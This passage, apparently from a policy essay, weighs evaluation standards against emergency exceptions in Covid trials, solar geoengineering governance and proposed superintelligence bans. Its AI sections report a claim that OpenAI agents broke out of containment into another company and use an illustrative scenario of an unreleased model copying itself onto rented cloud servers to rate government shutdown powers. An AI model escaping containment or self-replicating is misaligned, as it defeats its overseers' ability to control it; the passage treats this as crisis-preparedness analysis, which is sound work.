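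Later research supports London and Kimmelman's worry about quality. A case-control study, *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, compared early Covid papers in three leading medical journals with those journals' other work and found that the Covid papers were of below-average quality. *General medical publications during COVID-19 show increased dissemination despite lower validation* found that Covid papers also spread quickly and widely regardless of quality. Neither study measured harm to patients, but a weak paper is more dangerous when thousands of doctors read it.

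### Standards that protect procedure more than people

Critics of strict standards reply that some rules preserve procedure more than they protect people. For example, requiring a patient to sign a consent form in front of a researcher may expose both to infection without making the consent better informed.

Many institutions dealt with this by changing the procedure while keeping its purpose. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a study of Covid-19 research guidelines, found that most guidelines kept the traditional ethical principles but allowed more flexible ways to follow them. For instance, ethics committees met online, and researchers could obtain consent without meeting the patient.

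London and Kimmelman's five conditions are compatible with all of that. When deciding whether to keep a step, it helps to ask what harm it prevents and whether a quicker step would prevent it too. An online meeting can replace an in-person one, but skipping the advance registration of an analysis would save very little time and would let researchers choose whichever result looks best afterwards.

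### Exceptions that repeat

An exception can also weaken the standard for the next decision. London and Kimmelman warn that even small, uncoordinated studies can make patients and doctors reluctant to join a proper trial later. In AI, when one company makes an exception, its competitors may treat that as an emergency of their own. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British legislator, complains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) that each company feels compelled to speed ahead because its competitors are doing so.

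The earlier formula, with *p* as the chance that the measure helps, *D* as the loss from delay and *H* as the harm from failure, can include this cost. Let *K* be the expected harm from bad exceptions that this one makes more likely later. Acting now is better than waiting when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *K*, which means *p* > (*H* + *K*)/(*H* + *D*).

With *H* at 60 and *D* at 20, the bar was 0.75. The bar rises to 70/80, or about 0.88, if *K* is 10. It reaches 1 if *K* is 20, and then no amount of confidence justifies acting. On this model, an absolute rule makes sense when the precedent would do at least as much harm as the delay.

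The same calculation shows where the argument is weak. If the choice is now or never and the total benefit is 240, a *K* of 20 raises the threshold only from 0.2 to about 0.27. Nobody has measured *K*, so opponents of an exception can set it as high as they like. A standard can also lose public support if officials keep to it while people die for lack of a treatment that later proves to work.

### Consent and the proposed ban on solar geoengineering

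Nobody could opt out of a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), and many opponents of SRM think this matters more than any gap in the science.

In 2022 a group of about 60 climate scientists and governance scholars published an open letter, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. More than 600 academics now support the proposal. The signatories give three reasons:

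- the risks are poorly understood and "can never be fully known";
- hopes of using SRM later could weaken efforts to cut emissions now;
- no existing institution could control SRM fairly.

On the last point, they argue that the United Nations General Assembly cannot guarantee effective control, that five countries with vetoes dominate the Security Council, and that expert commissions cannot settle conflicts over values and over who should bear which risks.

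Governments that joined the agreement would stop funding the development of SRM technology, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. They would promise not to deploy technology developed by others. They would also oppose making SRM a policy option in international bodies, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The agreement would not ban climate research in general, and signatories would consider exceptions for local methods with few cross-border risks.

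The letter contains no exception for emergencies. Germany's environment agency explicitly rejects SRM even as a future emergency option, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*.

African governments are among the proposal's most important supporters. In July 2025 the continent's environment ministers declared their "unequivocal rejection" of SAI and other solar geoengineering and called for a non-use agreement. But SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM* (2025) points out that they did not endorse a ban on research, public funding or patents. In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* (2025), Aarti Gupta, who helped start the academic campaign, counts close to sixty countries in the Global South that have called for such an agreement or something similar.

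Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, told SRM360 that the ministers' statements were perfunctory. The rejection was one of 63 resolutions in a declaration, and two campaign groups celebrated it almost two weeks before the text was final. The early celebration is good evidence that campaigners had influence, but governments can sincerely adopt a campaigner's position. African negotiators had already defended this position in 2024, when they helped to defeat a Swiss proposal for an expert group on SRM.

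Ministers still might not represent public opinion. Hosea Patrick, who studies African views of SRM, reports from preliminary findings that most people are unfamiliar with it and have mixed feelings about its possible effects.

Supporters of SRM can answer that nobody consented to global warming either. If every country had to agree before anyone used SRM, a single government could block its use and leave others to suffer heat that it might have reduced. *Precaution Means Non-Use* correctly argues that consultation without the power to decide is not consent. But no climate policy has everyone's consent, so the most anyone can ask for with a planetary measure is a fair way of deciding together. If no such process exists, that is a reason to wait until one does, and perhaps to start building it.

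In April 2026 the European Union's governments backed a narrower restriction. In paragraph 39 of *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (Council of the European Union, 2026), ministers call for "a moratorium on deployment of SRM technologies", close monitoring of new projects and full application of the precautionary principle. They do not ask for a ban on research, and say the EU will keep discussing how to govern it.

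The conclusions are a political position and are not legally binding. The ministers made no exception for emergencies, but they also gave no condition for ending the moratorium. In 2023, the European Parliament had called for a non-use agreement because nobody had shown SRM to be safe and there was no full global consensus to accept it, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's list of official statements. Parliament at least named two things that might change its mind, although full global consensus is close to impossible.

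### Testing SAI without deploying it

Some opponents say that more research cannot settle the matter because nobody can test SAI's full effects without deploying it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) supports this argument in its May 2026 working paper. In passages quoted in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, UNEP says field experiments are "inherently limited in scope" and cannot resolve uncertainty about how the global climate would respond. UNEP also says that idealised models assume coordinated governments, stable deployment and good control.

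UNEP adds in the paper's summary of findings that researchers poorly understand regional differences, how ecosystems respond, and the long-term effects on relations between states. De Richter (2026) posted the summary online under the title *UNEP: Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*.

Testing how the climate would respond to released particles requires a release large enough to change the climate, which is already a deployment. But drug regulators also approve products without knowing their full effects, because rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Small releases can show how particles form and spread, and volcanic eruptions and models provide some evidence about the rest.

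A standard that requires full knowledge of SAI's effects before use is a permanent ban, and its supporters should call it that. If the standard requires less, someone has to specify how much knowledge is enough.

The non-use scholars openly want a ban. They think the decisive risks concern who would control the climate and what people harmed by SRM could do about it, and they write that research "cannot make an ungovernable technology governable". They also cite an advisory opinion in which, on their reading, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters, which would require developers to show that SRM is safe and governable.

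That demand is hard to reconcile with a ban on outdoor experiments and on public funding for the technology, because the ban would remove some of the means of meeting it. The scholars are consistent only if they think no experiment could ever be enough, and that seems to be their view.

UNEP doesn't go that far, and accepts "limited scientific inquiry" under international oversight despite its verdict that SRM is not viable. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* (2026), Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work UNEP cites, objects to the subtitle of UNEP's paper. Quagraine argues that UNEP confuses the claim that the evidence is too thin to justify deployment with the stronger claim that the evidence counts against SRM, and thinks the major scientific assessments do not support the stronger one. Anyone applying an evaluation standard has to distinguish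 a measure that has failed from one that does not yet have enough evidence to pass.

### Prohibiting advanced AI until it is shown to be safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

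The statement's two conditions correspond to the arguments from evidence and from consent. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Like the 2010 biodiversity decision on geoengineering, the statement does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met.

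In 2026 several campaigners and legislators called for a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (Miotti, 2026) that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban.

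US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards exist. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead proposed legislation to slow development, but some safety experts think his proposal would still allow dangerous progress.

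These campaigners want to restrict development as well as release, because an AI system may become dangerous before anyone decides to use it. An untested vaccine, by contrast, does no harm while it is in a freezer. Miotti points out that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and into another company. A test just before release comes too late for a system like that. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) makes this argument against relying on pre-deployment evaluations, and adds that there is no technical solution in sight for controlling AI much more capable than humans.

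This creates the same difficulty as SAI, since nobody can test a superintelligence without building one. Any scientific consensus before then would have to rest on theory and tests of weaker systems. Supporters of a conditional prohibition therefore need to say what evidence of that kind would persuade them.

### A later crisis, and whoever ignores the ban

The main objection to these bans is that they could make a future emergency worse. A government that turned to SRM in desperation after decades without research would have to act without knowing the likely effects. Parson thinks the non-use agreement would stop policymakers from making informed decisions about SRM, including a decision not to use it. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, told SRM360 that without research, regions such as Africa may have to face such decisions unprepared.

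Supporters of non-use can reply that modelling and ordinary climate science would continue, and that outdoor experiments could not remove the largest uncertainties. This counters the claim that a future government would know nothing, but it does not justify opposing IPCC assessments of SRM, which would help that government recognise bad proposals as well as good ones. The EU Council's moratorium largely avoids the objection because it covers only deployment, though ministers could still disagree over whether to fund research meant to prepare for later use.

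The other half of the objection is that careful countries would obey a ban and reckless ones would not. The non-use scholars answer that the danger of one powerful country acting alone is itself a reason for the ban, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Scientists call for international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering*. If governments made the commitments these scholars propose, refusing patents and promising not to deploy anyone else's technology, a start-up that hopes to sell SRM would lose much of its market. But a powerful country that stayed outside the agreement could still build its own aircraft. Other countries would then need to detect the programme and work out its effects, which is another reason for a ban to allow scientific research.

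An AI company may say it must continue because a rival will. But if nobody can control superintelligence, building it first gives no protection against a rival's version. Miotti therefore wants any American ban to come with an international policy to prevent and deter development everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would follow, though Hunt saw no sign that companies could or would arrange one themselves.

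The reply is much weaker if superintelligence can be controlled. A country that kept to the ban could then be powerless against one that broke it, so it would have good reason to want proof that its rivals had stopped too.

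## The case for preparing in advance

Some people propose doing the research and agreeing on the tests before a crisis, just as doctors can write a trial protocol before an outbreak. They want to avoid having to choose between acting on thin evidence and refusing to act. Someone can support this preparation without expecting the intervention to be used, since good evidence might lead governments to reject it.

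Mark Symes, who directs ARIA's programme on cooling the climate, argues for a "middle path between inaction and over-confidence". In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Symes (2026) wants critics to weigh the risks of research against those of the warming that current policies lead to, at least 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels.

### The "Arm the Future" argument

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out the argument for this position step by step in order to criticise it. Gardiner was responding to Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who had revived interest in geoengineering in 2006. Crutzen thought cutting emissions was much the better policy but called the hope that the world would do so "a pious wish". Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

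1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. The world has made little progress on this in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect better in the near future.
4. Without very substantial progress soon, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably fifty or more years from now.
5. Both options are bad.
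6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So if people have to choose, they should choose geoengineering.
8. They will not be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
9. So the research should start now.

Step 8 is too strong, because a desperate government with suitable aircraft could use solar radiation modification (SRM) without the research. That arguably helps the case for research, since refusing to study SRM does not guarantee that nobody will use it.

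The early steps look at least as plausible now as they did in 2010. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), the United Nations acknowledges that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. But missing a temperature target doesn't show that people will have only the two options in step 4.

### Whether the choice is forced

Gardiner points out that nobody making this argument claims the emergency has begun. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out and ask questions later, but someone worried about future drownings can build a wall around the pond.

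In the same way, governments could fund a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap. They could stockpile solar panels for rapid use, or set up an international programme to help climate refugees. Gardiner thinks anyone proposing SRM research should have to compare it with options like these.

Gardiner also applies the same reasoning to a family. Climate change may plunge the world into chaos and force the family to choose between fighting and starving. On this reasoning, the parents should take their children out of school now and train them for combat, because fighting is less bad than starving. Most people would think parents who did this were evading their responsibilities.

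However, SRM research has been cheap, whereas the family gives up its ordinary life to prepare. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology puts total global funding from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million, about half of it public. Governments can afford that and a solar stockpile. Gruener says that research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) should add to, not displace, the much larger investments in emissions cuts and adaptation.

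Gardiner's objection therefore works against people who present SRM research as the present generation's main obligation to future ones, but it is much weaker against people who want research as one precaution among several. Gardiner also asks this second group why they expect politics to deliver a modest, well-governed research programme if it is too broken to deliver any of the better options.

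### Who bears the burden

People alive now are failing to cut emissions, but people born later would probably face the choice about geoengineering, so saying that "we" may have to choose it blurs two groups. Gardiner argues that someone who endangers others through a moral failure owes them more than help with the least bad option. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or might have to run some of the risks of geoengineering itself. It would owe even more if it had cut emissions less because it knew its successors could fall back on SRM.

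The later generation might also do the right thing by using SRM and still have to live with having harmed innocent people whom climate change would have spared. Gardiner compares this, with some hesitation, to the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who gives up one child to the Nazis to save the other. Freiman (2022), who conditionally defends geoengineering in *Picking Our Poison*, describes Gardiner as perhaps its most notable moral critic.

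Supporters of research can accept nearly all of this objection. It shows that research can't settle the debt by itself. But refusing to do research doesn't settle it either, and a generation with both compensation and good evidence is better off than one with compensation alone.

### Whether research makes the emergency more likely

In the nine steps, research does not affect the chance of the emergency. Gardiner doubts this, because research could encourage governments to put off cutting emissions and so bring about the emergency it was meant to prepare for.

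A simple model shows how large that effect would have to be. Let *q* be the chance of the emergency without research, *L* the loss it would cause, and *G* the part of that loss that research would prevent. If research raises the chance of the emergency by *d*, it still reduces the expected loss when

(*q* + *d*)(*L* − *G*) < *qL*, which means *d* < *qG*/(*L* − *G*).

Suppose *q* is 20 per cent, *L* is 100 and *G* is 25. Research is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the emergency by less than about 6.7 percentage points. If research would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the limit falls to about 2.2 points. *G* includes any harm that research prevents by persuading a government not to use SRM. The model leaves out the cost of the research and the chance that it leads someone to use SRM when there is no emergency.

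People often call this worry *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when insurance or something else will cover the losses. *Geoengineering* uses the term "mitigation deterrence" instead, because the concern covers any way the prospect of geoengineering reduces efforts to cut emissions. For example, voters might worry less about emissions, or politicians might use SRM as an excuse not to cut them.

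David Roberts raised this worry with Dakota Gruener, the head of Reflective, in an interview, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026). He granted that researchers see SRM as a complement to emissions cuts, but worried that national leaders might take over the technology once researchers had shown that it worked. Gruener replied that the whole field is committed to SRM as a complement. The researchers' commitment is weak evidence of what those leaders would do.

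By Gardiner's figures, global emissions rose by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005, before Crutzen's article revived interest in SRM, so governments did not need SRM as an excuse for letting emissions rise. SRM research could still have added to emissions afterwards, but the effect would be hard to detect in national totals because fuel prices, economic growth and elections also affect them.

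An experiment can isolate part of the effect by telling some people about SRM and comparing their support for a carbon tax with that of people who were not told. That would test how voters react, but not whether a minister would quietly weaken an emissions target after reading a promising research report.

Some contributors told the Parliamentary Office that fears of mitigation deterrence had delayed rules for SRM research.

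### Whether research creates pressure to deploy

Gardiner also warns of "institutional momentum". Large projects tend to get finished once they start, partly because people want to justify what they have already spent and because the projects create institutions whose job is to promote them. On this view, the best time to stop a project may be before people's careers depend on it.

SRM now has a constituency. In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Commercial and philanthropic sources provided over $60 million for SRM research in 2025.

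None of this shows that research created the constituency. Joshua Elliott, whose initiative at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the summit, told Heatmap that the existing approach to climate change could no longer lead to a safe future. People who believe that might support SRM regardless of how much research had been done. Projects in this field also stop quite often; the SPICE and SCoPEx experiments were both cancelled. Evidence on whether funders and researchers still back SRM after bad results would help distinguish support driven by momentum from support driven by alarm about warming.

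Shuchi Talati, who founded a non-profit that works on SRM governance, thinks blocking open research is the greater danger. Talati (2025) argues in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that the work would then move to private companies or militaries, with no public oversight. Talati sits on ARIA's oversight committee and so is not a neutral judge of public programmes. But the argument has some support, because ARIA has faced public criticism and formal requests for information, while the start-up Stardust attracted little public attention until 2025.

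### ARIA's experiments

ARIA is spending £56.8 million on 22 research teams. It says it will not fund deployment. Of its five outdoor experiments, only one had started under ARIA funding by late 2026:

| Experiment | What the team does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | Pumps seawater onto winter ice to thicken it | Began in Canada in January 2026; first year of testing complete |
| Great Barrier Reef | Sprays seawater to brighten clouds | Building on earlier trials that ARIA did not fund |
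| Electrically charged fog | Charges a patch of fog the size of a tennis court | Possible in winter 2027/28 at three UK sites, if approved |
| British sea spray | Sprays seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | Not before 2028 |
| Minerals in the stratosphere | Exposes milligrams of dust in a container on a glider | Still in design |

ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* programme rules out toxic releases and requires the effects of every experiment to fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible. These rules keep the risks low, but they also restrict what ARIA can learn about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The only team working in the stratosphere will release nothing there and will recover all its samples.

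Each team must consult local communities and obtain an independent environmental and legal assessment. A committee of outside experts then reviews the plan and can recommend approving it, revising it or refusing funding. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, this recommendation is only advisory. The chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the decision but must publish the committee's letter and explain any disagreement with it. Committee members may criticise the decision in public.

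The sea-ice experiment went through this process in December 2025. Nine days after the committee sent its recommendations, ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding with conditions. In his letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he accepted that the two local communities had given free, prior and informed consent, and asked for more consultation with national and international Inuit bodies.

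Gur also required an independent check that the team had followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights. If the check found a serious problem, staff would have to review the experiments, but the letter did not say the experiments would automatically stop. ARIA therefore has a public standard with named judges, but as the funder it still makes the final decision.

### Reflective's list of unknowns

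Reflective began with an Uncertainty Database, released in March 2026, which lists what scientists don't know about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). It then based its research roadmap on the unknowns that could change a decision.

One of the most important uncertainties is how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would produce. Estimates from climate models differ by roughly a factor of two, and about 40 per cent of the difference comes from how particles form and grow in the stratosphere. Reflective's first outdoor phase would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total to observe this process directly. Reflective estimates that this phase could reduce the uncertainty by roughly a quarter, and that the next, larger phase could bring the reduction to about two-thirds. Even then, a government deciding whether to start cooling would still face about a third of today's uncertainty on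 this point.

Before each larger phase, reviewers would ask whether projections had meaningfully improved, whether they pointed to any way of using stratospheric aerosol injection that would reduce climate risks, and whether the next phase had the right systems in place and could answer questions that still mattered. If any answer was no, researchers would have to repeat the work or stop.

Reflective has deliberately not set the detailed pass marks and wants independent parties to agree on them before each phase begins. Leaving this to others is sensible because Reflective promotes SAI research, but the hardest part of the standard is still unwritten.

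Reflective estimates that the world needs at least ten years and $370 million to reach a well-informed decision about solar radiation modification (SRM), even if researchers work in parallel as much as possible. The world spent less than $370 million on all SRM research from 2007 to 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, a government that waits for an emergency before funding the research will not have the evidence it needs in time.

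### Stardust's private programme

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company founded in 2023, is making similar preparations for profit. It has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The company is developing its own reflective particles and the technology to disperse and monitor them, and it wants governments as customers. Its first outdoor experiments were due as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026).

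One of its founders, Yanai Yedvab, defends the work with a version of the argument Gardiner criticised. He told Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that nobody should want governments to find in a decade that they need the technology but the research isn't finished.

Yedvab has spoken of its possible use as a "safe and responsible and controlled option". An evaluation standard would have to specify how safe the particles must be, who would control them and who would check. In December 2025 Talati reported that Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research, had no outside oversight and had started lobbying the US government. The company was promising scientific papers for early 2026.

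Stardust has a conflict of interest that ARIA does not, because its investors need someone to buy the product. A government that bought the product and also relied on Stardust's monitoring would depend on the seller to judge whether it worked. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. A careful buyer would still want someone other than Stardust to run the instruments.

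### Rehearsing the decision

Good evidence may not be enough. In three two-day crisis simulations funded by ARIA, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over SAI. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing it. Players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room. Countries that could not check the evidence themselves could not negotiate on equal terms.

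Three games are a small sample, and the players were not governments. But negotiators could work on the unclear line between research and deployment now, while state-funded experiments are small and no country has started large-scale deployment.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs similar exercises for AI, in which participants play senior US officials responding to a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes more generally that the plans and tools for a crisis must exist long before it starts.

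### Preparing for AI crises

AI companies' safety policies mostly try to prevent disasters. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from preparing a joint response, but a few organisations pay for it, so too little gets done.

Governments also tend to prepare for the crisis they think most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's planners did not anticipate a disease that spread through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on predicting the right crisis. Planners imagine a wide range of crises and ask which government capabilities would help in many of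 them.

The scenarios cover four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each kind, the planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability is:

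- *applicable*: the scenario creates a need for it;
- *deployable*: a competent government could put it into action in time without specific preparation;
- *necessary*: the response would fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists;
- *effective*: on a three-point scale, from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis;
- *costly to others*: on a three-point scale, from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

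Raters give effectiveness and cost to others separate scores, so a powerful measure can't hide the damage it does.

Raters judge effectiveness, necessity and cost at the earliest moment in the scenario when there is a need, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They judge deployability later, at the last moment before delay would make the capability less effective or more costly, which gives an unprepared government the longest useful time to improvise.

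Mengesha and colleagues mention a case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose it does so at noon on Monday, the developer notices and tells the government at six that evening, and on Wednesday evening the copies start spreading to cloud companies abroad. The capability is a power to make cloud companies shut down the machines involved. The timings and ratings here are invented to illustrate the method:

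| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | Copies are running outside anyone's control |
| Effective | 3 of 3 | On Monday evening one company hosts them all |
| Necessary | Yes | Nothing else would stop copies that are already running |
| Costly to others | 2 of 3 | Other customers lose service for days, but the model endangers them too |
| Deployable without preparation | No | Two days is too short to create the legal power and find the right machines |

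The government therefore needs to create this power before a crisis. Whether it should be a priority depends on which rule the government uses to choose measures. The power qualifies under a "no-regret" rule, which requires at least some effect and no severe downside for others, and under a rule that counts only decisive measures. It fails a "do no harm" rule, which allows only measures with no downside beyond the money and effort they take.

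Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed. Coordinating government institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had most of the 13 might still fail. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats.

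At most two team members rated each capability, and the team considers the results tentative. If no government has ever tried a measure, the rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. The method also identifies what a government should have ready but not when to use it, so it can't replace an evaluation standard. Because raters assume that the government acts in good faith, they may underrate the danger of giving a bad government the power to switch off other people's computers.

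## Whether an emergency can be recognised in time

A government that has prepared for an emergency still has to decide when one has come. People who would act on thin evidence assume someone can tell a real emergency from a false or convenient one. People who would keep to the standard doubt that anyone can do this reliably under pressure. People who want to prepare assume a warning will come early enough for the preparations to help.

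Even an epidemic can take months to recognise. The West African Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, but health workers first suspected other diseases, and nobody confirmed Ebola until March 2014. A climate emergency is harder still to recognise, and most research on recognising emergencies in time concerns solar radiation modification (SRM). AI developers have a related problem, since people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a vaguely worded capability threshold.

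### Three conditions for an emergency

After Crutzen's 2006 article, supporters of research often described SRM as a last resort for a "climate emergency". Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, argued that they should drop this framing and that there were better reasons for considering SRM.

Climate scientists had no agreed definition of a climate emergency. Some people imagined a runaway greenhouse effect that would boil the oceans, which Horton dismissed as implausible. The more serious candidate was a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state and keeps changing on its own. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

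On Horton's definition, an emergency needs all of the following:

- *high risk*: the harm is reasonably likely and could be very large;
- *urgency*: the situation calls for a rapid response;
- *necessity*: people see the proposed response as essential to avoiding the loss.

Horton then considered about ten tipping points that scientists thought plausible, including the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, the death of tropical forests and a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries heat north. According to the IPCC assessment Horton used, none of them was all three of likely, highly damaging and abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but the damage looked manageable.

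Even if a tipping point had all three features, a government would still have to know whether the system had already tipped, whether anyone could reverse the change, and whether people could adapt instead. Horton expected the answers to be imprecise and hotly disputed.

The rest of the argument is political. Declaring an emergency concentrates power in a few hands, and governments have often abused that power. India's government restricted civil and political rights during the Emergency of 1975–77, citing the need to quell "internal disturbance". Horton also mentions Pinochet's Chile and the Roman Republic, which appointed dictators to deal with grave threats and eventually gave way to an empire. Horton accepts that good institutions can reduce the danger of abuse, but thinks this danger might still be a reason not to act, even when the climate threat is real.

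These examples support a general wariness of emergency rule, but they are weaker evidence about SRM itself, because a government could start spraying particles without jailing its opponents. The more relevant danger is that a few officials would make a decision affecting every country without having to persuade anyone else.

The scientific part of the argument depends on an assessment more than a decade old, and some researchers have since become more worried. Tropical coral reefs were not on Horton's list, but they may come closer to meeting the conditions than anything on it. Heat can bleach reefs across a whole region in a single season, and the people who depend on them for food can lose a great deal. But SRM would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the water, so it could not protect reefs fully.

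Horton conceded that an unknown and dangerous tipping point might exist, and that stratospheric aerosol injection, if it worked, appeared to be the only climate measure that could act on short notice. But Horton preferred *peak shaving*, in which governments would slowly increase solar radiation management to a modest level, hold it there while they cut emissions, and then reduce it. With this approach, nobody would have to recognise when an emergency began, though governments would still have to agree on when to start.

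### Whether SRM could stop a tipping point

An emergency measure is useful only if it can affect the emergency. In their commentary *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (2015), Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, including Horton, argue that SRM rarely could. Ice sheets and large forests respond slowly, so they may have been unstable for years by the time anyone notices them tipping. Restoring them could require cooling the planet well below its earlier temperature, and even that might fail.

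Other systems, such as monsoons, can change quickly, but these changes are regional. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) affects the whole planet and can itself disturb rainfall, so using it in response to a failed monsoon could add to the affected country's problems.

Sillmann and colleagues also point out that a government relying on climate models might use too much SRM. Scientists would use the models to work out how much cooling to attempt, but if the models had failed to predict the tipping point, they were probably not sensitive enough.

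The best recent survey of the evidence is more favourable to SRM, at least as a preventive measure. Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, reviewed 15 systems that might tip or undergo similar changes. They concluded that SRM would probably reduce the pressures towards tipping, at least partly, in nine. They were much less hopeful about stopping a change that had already begun:

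| System | Could SRM offset the pressures beforehand? | Could it reverse tipping under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Partly or largely | Probably not |
| Antarctic ice sheet | Unknown | Probably not |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Partly, or by more than needed | Uncertain, perhaps partly |
| Mountain glaciers | Partly or largely | Probably in part |
| Summer sea ice | Partly or largely | Probably, with enough local cooling |
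| Permafrost in northern forests | Largely | Probably not, if the thaw is abrupt |

In the table, "partly" means offsetting 25 to 75 per cent of the pressure and "largely" means 75 to 125 per cent. Futerman and colleagues call these figures imprecise best guesses. They assume a well-run programme with fairly even cooling, and many of the models they rely on are too simple to show a system tipping.

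The effects of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) also depend on where the aerosols are released. *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies in one climate model. For the same temperature target, releases at high latitudes protected the Greenland ice sheet and northern permafrost better, while releases at low latitudes protected coral reefs and the Amazon better. Depending on the strategy, SAI either raised or lowered the risk of Antarctic ice sheet collapse. A government would therefore need to know which emergency it faced, because a programme designed to save one system could leave another worse off.

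This evidence weakens the case for keeping SRM in reserve until there is an emergency. If the aim is to prevent tipping, the best time to start is before anyone can see it happening. But a government acting that early cannot plausibly claim that it has no time for evaluation, so arguments for using SRM as prevention weaken the case for exempting it from an evaluation standard.

Starting early also creates a political problem. Barrett, Lenton and colleagues, in *Climate engineering reconsidered*, conclude that governments may not allow SAI until it is too late for it to work. Without visible signs of disaster, countries that expect to lose from SAI have good reason to object. They might offer help in return for restraint, threaten sanctions or force, or release particles that warm the planet.

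### How much warning a government would need

A warning is useful only if it arrives early enough for the response to work. Let *W* be the number of years between a convincing signal and the last moment when cooling could still help. Let *A* be the time it takes scientists and governments to agree that the signal is real, *B* the time to build the aircraft, and *C* the time to reach a useful level of cooling. An emergency programme can work only if

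*W* ≥ *A* + *B* + *C*.

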